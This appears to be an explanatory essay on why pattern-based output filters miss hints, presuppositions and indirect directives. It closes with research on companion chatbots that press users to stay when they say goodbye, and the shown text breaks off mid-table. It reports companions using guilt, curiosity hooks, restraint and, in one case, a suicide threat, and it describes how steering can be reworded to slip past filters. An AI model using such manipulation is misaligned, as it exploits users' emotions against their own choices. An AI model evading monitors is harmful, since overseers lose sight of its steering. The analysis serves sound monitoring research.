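# Why pattern-based output filters miss implicit persuasion and indirect directives

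## Output filters, and how speakers mean more than they say

An output filter automatically checks the text an AI system writes and flags it, blocks it or lets it pass. Developers use such filters to catch abuse, dangerous instructions and leaked personal data, and can also use them to catch steering language, which is text that pushes its reader toward a belief or an action, openly or not. Open steering ("Buy it today") is easy to recognise from its wording, but hints, polite pressure and claims presented as already accepted are harder. These belong to pragmatics, the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies how people convey more than their words literally mean.

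In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that a firm in another city has offered her a job, and that she is uneasy about leaving her father, who lives alone. The chatbot answers: "It's natural to hesitate. Now that you've outgrown your current team, the move is mostly a question of timing. Most parents adjust sooner than their children expect. How will you feel in five years if you're still at the same desk?"

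The reply contains no orders, no "should" or "must", and no advertising language, so a filter that searches for these would find nothing. Most readers would still say that it favours the move. Its second sentence takes for granted that she has outgrown her team. The remark about parents in general implies that her own father will be fine, and the closing question has only one comfortable answer. A search for "now that", "most" or "still" would match the reply, but it would also match recipes and bug reports. The most telling fact is that the user never spoke of outgrowing anyone, which a filter could learn only from her message.

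### Three kinds of filter

A lexical filter checks a reply's words, phrases or word counts. In the simplest version, a person writes a list ("buy now", "you must", "act fast") and the filter flags any reply that contains an entry. In a learned version, a program uses labelled examples to assign each word a weight, then flags a new reply if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Both versions take very little computation to run. Anyone can inspect the full list or set of weights, which fits in a file, and the developer can identify the words that triggered a flag.

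A trained classifier is a neural text model that developers have fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples to output a yes-or-no label or a score. It usually reads only the reply, though developers can train it on the reply together with the user's message. Unlike a word list, it represents each word in context, so it can treat "you must be tired" and "you must sign" differently. The main expense is paying people to label examples at the start. After that, each reply takes one pass through a model that is usually much smaller than the chatbot. A classifier is harder to inspect than a word list because developers can change a word and see how the score changes, but they have no list to read. It learns to flag whatever the examples labelled as steering happened to have in common.

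An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to assess whether a text has some property. The prompt can include the whole conversation, a definition of what to look for, and a request for reasons. The judge needs no labelled examples, and a developer can change the standard by rewriting a sentence in the prompt. But every check requires another call to a large model, which adds delay and can cost as much as generating the reply. Because the judge gives its reasons in plain English, it seems the easiest filter to inspect, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

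*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 papers on computational persuasion, describes much the same trade-off. Older rule-driven and feature-based models were easier to interpret but worked within narrow domains. Large language models pick up subtle cues from context but are harder to interpret and evaluate. The survey treats them as promising but not yet reliable judges of persuasion, and adds that a judge that is itself open to persuasion may be swayed by the text it is assessing.

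### Words, acts and effects

All three kinds of filter take in text and return a verdict, so it matters whether the text itself contains the steering. Most later work on this question uses a distinction that the philosopher J. L. Austin drew in *How To Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures from 1955. A speaker performs a locutionary act by uttering certain words with a certain sense and reference. In saying them, the speaker also performs an illocutionary act, such as warning, ordering or promising. The speaker may also perform a perlocutionary act, which is bringing about an effect on the hearer, such as alarm or conviction, by saying them. In Austin's example, a man says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words, and the illocutionary act is urging, advising or ordering the hearer to shoot her. The perlocutionary act, if there is one, is persuading the hearer to do it.

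A directive is an illocutionary act meant to get the hearer to do something, such as an order, a request or a piece of advice. An imperative is a grammatical form, and an utterance is often one but not the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a passenger in a crowded subway who says "You're standing on my foot." This is literally a statement of fact, but the speaker most likely wants the other person to move. A directive whose literal form is something else is an indirect directive, and John Searle proposed an account of how hearers recognise one. Even a hearer who understands every word of "You'll be more punctual in the future" may have to ask whether it is a prediction, a command or a threat.

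Persuasion is an effect of speech. Austin's test is whether a speaker can perform the act by announcing it. Speakers can warn by saying "I warn you that" and argue by saying "I argue that", but they cannot convince by saying "I convince you that". A warning succeeds once the hearer understands what was said and that it was a warning. Convincing depends on what happens in the hearer afterwards, so we can establish that someone argued for something without asking whether they convinced anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) gives the example of a warning that the ice is thin, where the same warning may persuade one person to keep off and encourage another to take the risk.

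Austin argued that almost any utterance can have almost any effect on a listener if the circumstances are special enough. Someone may convince me that a woman is an adulteress by asking whether it was not her handkerchief in another man's bedroom, or persuade a man by "gently mentioning" that his aged parents are still in the Third Reich. A sensible word list for a filter would not include "handkerchief" or "parents".

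Grammar determines whether a sentence contains an imperative, but whether it is a directive also depends on the situation, and whether it persuades depends on the reader. Bozdag and colleagues quote the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who defines persuasion as a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. Persuasion in this sense depends on both the speaker's intention and the effect on the reader. A filter can look for an attempt to persuade or for the kind of wording that has persuaded readers before, but in the second case its result is a prediction of whether the text will persuade.

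Austin was less sure about insinuation. It seems to rest on shared convention, as warning does, but a speaker can't insinuate something by saying "I insinuate that". He was inclined to treat insinuating and implying as clever effects more than acts.

### Implicature, presupposition and face

H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) introduced the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. Grice's theory is that the hearer infers it by assuming the speaker is cooperating, which means saying enough, saying what is true, staying relevant and being clear. In the standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies "I have to work," which implies that she isn't going. Had Alan asked what she was doing today, the same words would have conveyed only that she was going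 to work. A filter that reads only the reply has to treat both answers alike because its input is identical. Barb can also take back the implied refusal without contradicting herself, by adding that she might get away early, so implicature is useful to anyone who may later want to deny having meant something.

A presupposition is a claim that a speaker takes for granted instead of asserting. Someone who asks "Has your brother stopped smoking?" presupposes that he used to smoke, and a plain yes or no accepts that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes the usual test: a presupposition tends to survive when the sentence becomes a question or a denial. For example, "He hasn't stopped smoking" still implies that he smoked. Particular words and constructions, known as triggers, carry presuppositions, so a lexical filter can search for them. But the triggers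 include "know", "stop", clauses with "before" and "after", and descriptions beginning with "the", so a filter that flagged them all would flag nearly every reply. Even a filter that flagged only "now that you've" would catch both "Now that you've outgrown your current team", which presupposes the outgrowing, and "now that you've installed the update", which is usually harmless.

Face is a person's wish to be approved of and to be left free to act. The idea comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, and Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) built a theory of polite speech on it. HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) calls the wish for approval positive face and the wish not to be imposed upon negative face, which requests and commands threaten. EBSCO's reference entry lists being indirect and asking a question among the ways speakers soften the threat. A woman whose neighbour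 is playing loud music might say "I've got an early start tomorrow." Her request is off-record, meaning that she can deny having made it if the neighbour takes offence. Course notes from Hong Kong Polytechnic University call the theory controversial, but its consequence for filters does not depend on the details. The more tactfully someone pushes, the fewer of the usual signs of pushing appear in the words, and a polite chatbot will phrase most of its harmless suggestions in the same way.

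### Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Some attempts to influence a reader are acceptable. Few people would want a filter to stop a chatbot from listing the evidence against smoking, for example. Persuasion by reasons is usually contrasted with manipulation, with coercion as a further category. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, calls it "both important and difficult" to tell manipulation from other forms of power such as persuasion. Lawmakers also have to make this distinction, since the EU bans some manipulative uses of AI.

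*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) starts with ordinary cases. Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, she plans to do another, and his reasons haven't changed her mind. He might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, make her feel guilty, nag her, threaten to sulk, or exploit something she fears. People call all of these manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what the tactics have in common.

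Some accounts hold that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, for instance because the influence is hidden. This fits misdirection well but fits nagging and guilt trips badly, since the target can hardly fail to notice them. A looser version, which counts any non-rational influence as manipulative, includes dressing up for an interview and graphic warnings about smoking. Other philosophers describe manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a bad reason, but nagging and emotional blackmail need no trick. A third account describes manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a patient takes a drug because the doctor will be upset otherwise. This leaves out pure misdirection, which puts no pressure on anyone, and most defenders of the account say only that some manipulation works this way. Defining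 manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why one word should name both.

These disagreements would change a filter's verdicts, as the reply about the job shows. On a trickery account, the verdict depends largely on whether the user really has outgrown her team. On some versions it also depends on whether the speaker believes she has, which is an odd question to ask about a chatbot. On the hidden-influence account, the verdict depends on whether she notices what the second sentence assumes. On the pressure account, the reply would probably pass, unless a gloomy picture of the next five years counts as pressure.

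Sometimes there is no neutral wording to compare a text against. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Both descriptions are true, and a surgeon has to give one of them first. A speaker can still exploit this unavoidable influence, so not every choice of wording is innocent. People who label texts for a filter have to judge such cases, and two careful labelers could disagree.

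### How to count what a filter catches

In a hypothetical test, a developer runs a filter on 100 labelled replies. Of these, 15 steer the reader openly, 5 do so implicitly, and 80 do not steer the reader at all.

| Replies | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open steering | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Implicit steering | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Innocent | 80 | 8 | 72 |

The base rate is the share of all replies the filter reads that are real cases, here 20%. Recall is the share of real cases that the filter catches, which is 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent replies that it flags, which is 8 of 80, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real cases, which is 16 of 24, or about 67%. Accuracy is the share of all replies that the filter gets right, which is 88%.

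The filter caught only one of the five cases of implicit steering, a recall of 20%. Accuracy barely reflects this weakness because the 80 innocent replies dominate the figure, and a filter that flagged nothing would score 80%. Accuracy would have been 87% if the filter had missed all five implicit cases and 92% if it had caught them all. Overall recall also obscures the weakness, because open cases outnumber implicit ones by three to one in this set.

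Precision depends heavily on the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 2% of replies steer the reader, a filter with the same recall and false-positive rate has a precision of 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or about 14%, so about six of every seven alarms are false. A test set with a much higher share of steering replies than real traffic will therefore make a filter look more usable than it is.

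Many filters return a score instead of a yes or no, and the developer chooses the threshold for a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more real cases but also wrongly flags more innocent ones. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a filter without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the filter scores a random real case above a random innocent one, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 50%. The filter in the table has only two scores, flagged and passed. Twenty real cases and 80 innocent ones form 1,600 pairs. The filter flags the real case and passes the innocent one in 1,152 pairs, and gives both the same score in 416. Adding half of the ties to the 1,152 gives 1,360 of 1,600, an AUROC of 85%. For the five implicit cases alone, the AUROC is 55%.

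These figures all assume the labels are correct. Austin remarked that people may agree on a speaker's exact words, and on what they refer to, and still disagree on whether they were an order, a threat or just advice. If the labellers had overlooked the four implicit cases that the filter missed, and had marked them innocent, measured recall would have risen to 16 of 16 and accuracy to 92%, with no change to the filter.

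## One request in nine wordings, tested against a keyword filter

"Can you pass the salt?" is grammatically a question about the hearer's ability, but at dinner it is a request, and a guest who says "yes" and goes on eating has misunderstood it. Searle's *Indirect Speech Acts* (1975) uses this sentence to explain how hearers infer the request from the question. The explanation also helps show how much of that inference a list of phrases could replace.

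### From a question to a request

Searle's account starts from the conditions that make a request appropriate. The University of Mosul's *Pragmatics Indirect Speech Acts PHD* (2025) lists four of them for the salt example. The preparatory condition is that the hearer can pass the salt, and the sincerity condition is that the speaker wants the hearer to. The propositional content condition is that the speaker is talking about something the hearer will do in the future. The essential condition is that the utterance counts as an attempt to get the hearer to do it.

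Taken literally, "Can you pass the salt?" asks only whether the preparatory condition holds. Searle reconstructed the rest of the hearer's reasoning in ten steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The speaker has asked whether I am able to pass the salt.
2. I assume the speaker is cooperating, so the question has some point.
3. Nothing in the setting suggests a theoretical interest in my ability to pass salt.
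4. The speaker probably knows already that the answer is yes.
5. So this is probably more than a question.
6. A request is appropriate only if the hearer is able to do the thing requested.
7. So a "yes" would confirm one of the conditions for asking me to pass the salt.
8. People at dinner use salt and often ask each other to pass it.
9. So the speaker has alluded to a condition for a request that he or she probably wants me to carry out.
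10. Since I can see no other likely purpose, the speaker is probably asking me to pass the salt.

As Searle recognized, nobody at dinner goes through these steps consciously. They set out the information that the conclusion depends on, and only the first step comes from the sentence itself. Steps 3, 4 and 8 need facts about the setting and the speaker. A physiotherapist who puts the same question to a patient whose arm has just come out of plaster may really want to know the answer, so the sentence may be only a question.

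The conditions also explain why indirect requests fall into groups. A speaker can ask about the hearer's ability ("Can you...?") or about the future act ("Will you...?"), state a wish ("I'd like you to..."), or bring up the reasons for acting ("Why not...?"). Someone writing a list for a filter could write down the usual phrasings for each condition.

Some of these phrasings are so standard that listeners hardly need the ten steps. Linguists call this conventional indirectness. Frost, Nagano and Zane (2024), in *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention*, describe earlier research in which listeners seemed to automatically take "can you" or "could you" plus an instruction as a request when the context allowed it. Children understand such requests from about the age of two. Non-conventional indirectness has no set form. Someone who says "It's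 cold in here" may want the heater on, but the sentence doesn't mention the heater or the listener.

Request conventions depend on particular words, which a lexical filter can match. "Are you able to open the door?" means nearly the same as "Could you open the door?", but *Requests and apologies in two languages among bilingual speakers* (Bar On and Meir, 2022) cites work suggesting that English speakers can add "please" only to the second.

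Even a conventionally worded request can be ambiguous. Blum-Kulka's *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987) describes an experiment in which people classified sentences as requests, as literal questions or as open to both readings. Half judged "can you open the window" to be open to both, in both English and Hebrew. When the sentence included "please", everyone read it as a request, so the word could help a filter detect requests. But speakers who want to disguise a request as a question tend to leave it out, according to research that Bar On and Meir cite. A filter that relied on "please" would therefore do worst on the requests that speakers were trying to hide.

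### Nine degrees of directness

In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka and her colleagues compared requests and apologies across several languages in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realisation Project. Participants read descriptions of everyday situations, such as a student wanting to borrow a classmate's notes, and wrote what they would say. The researchers sorted the core of each request into one of nine strategies, ordered from most to least direct.

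Five of the strategies are direct. In a "mood derivable" request, the grammar signals the request, usually through an imperative. A performative names the act ("I'm asking you to move your car"), and a hedged performative softens this ("I would like to ask you to move your car"). In an obligation statement, the speaker tells hearers what they should or must do, and in a want statement, the speaker expresses a wish.

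Two strategies are conventionally indirect. A suggestory formula phrases the request as a suggestion, as in "How about cleaning up?" A query preparatory asks about a condition for the request, such as ability or willingness. Searle's salt question is an example.

The last two wordings are hints, which are non-conventionally indirect. A strong hint mentions an object or element involved in the requested act. A mild hint mentions none, so the hearer can recognise it as a request only from the setting.

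How much a filter catches depends on how often people use each strategy, because a list can include the formulas but not the hints. Gao (1999), in *Features of request strategies in Chinese*, reports that speakers of every language in the project overwhelmingly preferred conventionally indirect requests. Australian English was the least direct. Conventional and non-conventional indirect forms together made up 90% of its requests, according to *Australian English Requests*, a summary from CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota. Most of the requests used "could you", "would you" or "would you mind", so a short list of phrases would have caught the majority of them.

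The pattern varies across languages. Ogiermann, in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (2009), found that conventionally indirect requests were the most common kind in English and German, and notes that other researchers give direct requests a central role in Polish and Russian. Bar On and Meir describe English speakers as favouring questions with words like "could", and Hebrew speakers as favouring plainer statements softened with *bevakasha* ("please"). In their study, 60 bilingual adults in Israel responded to 36 scenarios in each language, and those who had grown up with one dominant language carried its habits into the other. The wording of an English request therefore depends partly on the writer's language background.

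Gao points out that all the project's languages except Hebrew were Germanic or Romance. In Chinese, an imperative is often the proper and polite way to ask, especially with *qing* ("please") in front. A literal translation of "Why don't you close the window?" sounds like a complaint that the hearer should have closed it long ago. A developer therefore couldn't translate an English list into Chinese and expect it to work. The entry for "why not" would tend to match criticism, and the rule for imperatives would matter more than it does in English.

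These figures come from people asking for favours, mostly small ones. An assistant's advice usually concerns the user, so the assistant has different reasons for being direct or indirect. The 90% figure and the preference for "could you" may not hold for chatbot replies.

### A filter with five patterns

This test is a constructed illustration, not a study. A patient is due for an operation, and an assistant's reply pushes her to go ahead without a second opinion. The filter flags any sentence that begins with a base-form verb, as English imperatives do. It also flags any sentence that contains the exact phrase "you should", "I recommend", "why not" or "could you", regardless of capitalization.

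| Strategy | Wording | Matching pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Mood derivable | Skip the second opinion. | Initial imperative |
| Performative | I recommend skipping the second opinion. | "I recommend" |
| Hedged performative | I would recommend skipping the second opinion. | None |
| Obligation statement | You should skip the second opinion. | "you should" |
| Want statement | I'd like you to skip the second opinion. | None |
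| Suggestory formula | Why not skip the second opinion? | "why not" |
| Query preparatory | Could you skip the second opinion? | "could you" |
| Strong hint | A second opinion would delay the operation by three weeks. | None |
| Mild hint | Your surgeon has done this hundreds of times. | None |

The filter catches five of the nine wordings. The innocent sentences below come from ordinary exchanges in which the assistant gives information or is being friendly.

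| Innocent sentence | Matching pattern |
|---|---|
| Have a good trip on Saturday. | Initial imperative |
| You should receive the letter by Friday. | "you should" |
| The insurer won't pay and hasn't explained why not. | "why not" |
| The clinic closes at five. | None |
| Your appointment is on the second floor. | None |
| The results usually take about a week. | None |
| Both hospitals have a car park. | None |
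| The second opinion arrived on Tuesday. | None |
| "Biopsy" comes from two Greek words. | None |

Recall is 5 of 9, or about 56%. The filter raises eight flags, five of them correct, so precision is about 63%. The false-positive rate is 3 of 9, or 33%. If only 2% of the sentences in real traffic were directives, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 3%. These numbers don't measure how real filters perform, because they depend on the sentences chosen for the test. Three of the innocent sentences were written to trigger the filter, and a different nine might have produced no false alarms.

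The developer can fix two of the misses by adding "I would recommend" and "I'd like you to" to the filter, which raises recall to 7 of 9, or 78%. The developer can also easily remove the false alarms by counting "why not" only at the start of a sentence and ignoring "you should receive" and "have a good trip". Precision on these eighteen sentences would then be 100%.

New text would bring up more exceptions. If the filter ignored "you should see" to avoid flagging predictions like "You should see a blue light on the router", it would miss some advice, such as "You should see a doctor". Each such correction makes the list longer and harder to check, though not impossible.

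The two hints are harder to catch with keywords. "Would delay" and "hundreds of times" are weak signs of a directive, and they would match many news stories and product reviews. The developer could add "second opinion" to the list, which would catch the strong hint but also flag "The second opinion arrived on Tuesday." The filter would still miss the mild hint, which mentions only the surgeon's experience.

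A topic phrase can sometimes be enough to produce the right response. Frost and colleagues describe an experiment in which children helped an adult copy a picture that the adult could no longer see. The adult sometimes gave hints, such as "I don't remember the color of the grass." Autistic children supplied the information as successfully as other children, although they scored lower on tests of inferring what other people think. The experimenters suggested that the autistic children might have responded to the phrase "color of the grass" without recognising the speaker's intention. A filter could also match topic phrases if it already had a list of the decisions a user was hesitating over, but it would also flag neutral answers about those decisions.

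A list that caught all seven formulas and neither hint would have a recall equal to the share of directives that are not hints. It would catch 90% of an assistant's directives if one in ten were a hint, and 40% if six in ten were. Using the filter may change that share. If a system rewrites every flagged reply until it passes but keeps the same advice, the only directives that reach the user will be ones the list does not cover, however high its measured recall was beforehand.

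The keyword list also doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. In the seven direct and conventional wordings, changing "skip" to "get" reverses the advice but doesn't change any of the filter's results. A filter for directives would flag both "You should get a second opinion" and its opposite, so a developer who wanted to stop only harmful steering would need another way to tell them apart.

### One sentence in two settings

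The innocent list includes "The clinic closes at five," which belongs there if a user preparing a leaflet has asked for the opening hours. But suppose a user writes at half past four that her calf has been swollen since the morning and she is wondering whether to leave it until tomorrow. If the assistant replies, "The clinic closes at five," the sentence is a directive, because it clearly implies that she should go today.

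As with Barb's "I have to work", a filter that reads only the sentence must treat both cases alike, so it gets one of them wrong. This is true whether the filter is lexical, a trained classifier or an LLM judge. More patterns, more training examples or a larger model would not help, because the missing information is not in the sentence.

How much this matters depends on *p*, the share of the sentence's uses that are directives. A rule that always passes the sentence has an error rate of *p*, and one that always flags it has an error rate of 1 − *p*. No rule based only on the sentence can do better than the smaller of the two. If one use in twenty is a directive, always passing the sentence is right 95% of the time, but recall for that sentence is zero. Always flagging it gives 100% recall but only 5% precision.

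For a whole stream of text, the lowest possible error rate of a sentence-only filter is the average of this smaller number over all sentences, weighted by how often each occurs:

lowest error = Σ P(s) × min(p(s), 1 − p(s))

Here P(s) is the frequency of sentence *s*, and p(s) is the share of its uses that are directives. "You should skip the second opinion" adds almost nothing to the sum because it is nearly always a directive. A sentence adds the most when half of its uses are directives.

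The setting can include what people know but haven't said. In an example from Frost and colleagues, a passenger in a car with a broken heater tells the driver, "It's cold in here." If the passenger knows that the heater is broken, and the driver is aware of this, the remark is probably just a comment. If the passenger doesn't know, the same words are probably a request to turn the heater on.

An online experiment tested whether people use such differences. In it, 26 autistic and 26 non-autistic college students read short stories that ended with an ambiguous remark, then chose between a literal paraphrase and one that treated the remark as a request. The story's context helped predict their choices, as did their scores on a separate test of identifying emotions. Students with higher scores were more likely to choose the correct paraphrase. An autism diagnosis did not improve the prediction.

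People from different backgrounds may also disagree about which hints are clear. Gao recalls a 1989 seminar about letters in which Chinese listeners asked Radio Australia for textbooks. Almost all the Chinese students at the seminar thought the best letters began with hints or consisted mainly of them. The Australian staff who had received the letters found the hints annoying because it took them much longer to work out what the writers wanted. One anecdote proves little, but it gives a developer a reason to ask who labelled a filter's examples before trusting its measured recall.

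A filter can also read the conversation, so the clinic example does not show that all filters must fail. A lexical filter could apply a stricter rule to any reply that followed "should I wait" or "wondering whether to", and a trained classifier or an LLM judge could read the whole exchange. Chatbot conversations are mostly text, so a filter can often have nearly all the evidence the user has. In the clinic example, it would also need the time of day. A developer can check whether a filter uses the conversation by keeping the reply, swapping the user's message and seeing whether the score changes.

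The example shows that a sentence-only filter cannot avoid some errors, but not that it is usually wrong. The number of these errors depends on how often assistants write sentences whose force changes with the setting, and measuring that would require a sample of real replies.

### The case for a word list

The strongest reason to use a lexical filter is that so much indirect language is formulaic. *Asking for help* (2025) gives five ways to ask for the same help, and treats "Can you help me with this?" as the highly conventional, standard one. The others are "Please help me with this!", "Help me with this!", "Will you help me with this?" and "You can help me with this." All but the last begin with words that a filter could easily list. The last is phrased as a statement, and a rule that matched "you can" would also match "You can see the castle from here." Even so, a filter that covered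 only the other four would catch much of what English speakers say when they want help.

If assistants have learned these habits from human text, a list of a few hundred phrases might catch most of their open advice and most of their conventionally indirect advice. This is a guess, but a developer could check it with little effort by having people label the directives in a few thousand replies and counting how many use a listed phrase.

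Since a word list costs far less to run than an LLM judge, a developer can run the list on every reply and send the judge only the replies it flags. In the constructed test, a good judge could have cleared the three false alarms among the eight flagged sentences, but it would never have received the four directives the list missed. Adding a judge after a word list therefore improves precision but leaves recall the same or lowers it. To find the hints, the developer would also have to send the judge some replies that the list did not flag.

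A keyword list is easy to inspect, so anyone who sees it flag "You should receive the letter by Friday" can propose an exception. An outside auditor can also reproduce the flags by running the list on the same replies.

A fixed list also makes comparisons over time simpler. If a developer runs two versions of an assistant on the same prompts and the second produces half as many flags, the difference must come from the assistant's outputs, because the filter has not changed. The assistant may be giving less advice, or it may have moved from "you should" to hints, and the developer cannot tell which from the count alone.

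BiasClear is an open-source tool that scans text for persuasive patterns. According to its page on PyPI, a public index of Python software, it detects framing, anchoring (setting a starting point that colours later judgments), false consensus and more than 30 rhetorical patterns. It takes the idea of a fixed filter further with a "frozen ethics core", which the page describes as "immutable code, not tunable weights". The developer argues that a detection system that can learn can also learn to stop detecting. A separate layer can add new patterns, the developer says, but only after several people have confirmed them and within a limit on false positives.

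The argument has some force, because retraining a classifier on new labels can unintentionally make it more tolerant of some kind of steering, whereas a frozen rule changes only when someone edits it. According to PyPI, the core is also immune to prompt injection, in which text contains instructions meant to take control of a model that reads it. Ordinary pattern matching has this advantage over an LLM judge because it does not follow instructions.

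Freezing the rules also has drawbacks. Because the code is public, anyone can run the tool on a text and reword it until nothing matches. And when a new assistant develops new habits of phrasing, the rules stay the same unless people notice the habits and add patterns for them.

The sample inputs on PyPI are fairly blatant. One is "The data clearly proves that this approach is the only viable option", and another begins "Studies overwhelmingly show". Both use emphatic words that a list could include. "Your surgeon has done this hundreds of times" also appeals to authority, but in a plain statement that may well be true. The package page reports no recall, precision or false-positive rate, so it gives no evidence of how well the tool would handle either kind of sentence.

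## How companion apps press users to stay when they say goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. They earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so most of them gain when people chat for longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected the apps' replies to goodbyes such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers labelled the replies by hand, so the collection can be used to examine how much of the pressure in real replies a filter could recognise from the words.

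### 1,200 replies to a goodbye

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including "gtg" and "ttyl". About 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, contained one, as did 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with a wellness app called Flourish. The share rose above half in the longest conversations. A manual check of a random sample confirmed that the list was highly accurate, so matching words works well for detecting users' goodbyes.

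The researchers audited six popular apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. In each trial, GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, then the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared set and saved the reply. They ran 200 trials per app, and people had to read the replies. The replies came from the real apps, but no human user was leaving.

Two of the authors read the replies, drew up six categories of manipulative tactic and sorted the replies into them.

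| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | Holds out a benefit for staying | 15.5% |
| Restraint | Implies that the user can't leave without permission | 13.4% |
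| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3.2% |

The shares add up to 107%, so some replies must have used more than one tactic.

PolyBuzz used at least one of them in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The researchers' overall figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure to 31%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an average user encounters them, because each app counts equally regardless of how many users it has.

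The two coders agreed almost perfectly. But they had devised the categories themselves from the same replies, so their agreement doesn't show that outsiders would distinguish warmth from manipulation in the same way.

Human users report similar pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them into further conversation and claimed to need their care. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. The sample is small, and the researchers found some participants through their posts about their experiences, so the study can't show how common such messages are.

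### Which replies kept people talking

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who each chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and said goodbye when told to. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

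In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, though the neutral reply was slightly different. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, among other things.

| Reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
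| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective was a curiosity hook: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It led partly because it invites the answer "What is it?", which already counts as a message. Each tactic had only one wording, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a tactic from the effect of its wording.

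The extra messages were often attempts to leave. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, anger helped explain the extra messages but not the extra time. For the hook, curiosity helped explain both. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook worked just as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, and it raised curiosity but not enjoyment.

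Readers rated every manipulative reply, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral one. Yet the hook did not make them significantly more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas said that people are poor at detecting this kind of manipulation. The ratings support a milder conclusion, that people can notice the manipulation when asked about it but don't hold it against the app. Noticing may still protect them. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, 2026), a summary for a later talk, reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent.

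### Five ways to ask, and a formula for choosing

We can use Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness to sort these replies by how openly they press the user to stay. A request to stay threatens the user's negative face, the wish to be left free to act. A goodbye can also hurt the positive face of the one left behind, because it may suggest that their company is no longer welcome. Someone making a request can choose among five strategies, which the University of Southampton's *Social interaction and face* illustrates with a person at a bus stop who has no money for the fare.

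| Strategy | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Bald, on record | Says "Give me some money!" |
| On record, with positive politeness | Says "Be a pal, and lend me something till tomorrow." |
| On record, with negative politeness | Apologises, then asks "could I possibly borrow some money until tomorrow?" |
| Off record | Says "Oh no, I'm out of cash" |
| No request | Walks home |

Positive politeness appeals to closeness, and negative politeness shows reluctance to impose. A speaker's intention is clear on record, as the University of Southampton's *Face Threatening Acts* (2009) explains, while off record nobody can hold the speaker to one intention. The nine request wordings in the keyword test ranked sentences by directness, but the politeness strategies also account for how a speaker softens an open request.

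Brown and Levinson proposed that the choice depends on the weight of the request:

weight = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

The heavier the request, the further down the table a speaker should go. On an invented scale from 1 to 5, borrowing a bus fare from a close friend might score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which allows "Lend me two pounds." Borrowing the same fare from a manager the speaker barely knows might score 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, which calls for an apology or a hint. The size of the imposition depends on the culture. Some linguists reject the formula, arguing that whether a remark threatens anyone's face depends on the conversation around it.

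After four pairs of messages, a companion is still almost a stranger to the user. The user also has some power over the app because they can delete it. Under the formula, even a small request to stay should therefore be made with some tact. A blunt reply sounds natural only between people who are already close, so a companion that uses one acts as if it and the user were already close.

### Four replies and the words in them

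The four replies below come from the experiment, some of them shortened. The innocent sentences in the last column are invented.

| Reply | Strategy | Words a filter could match | Innocent use |
|---|---|---|---|
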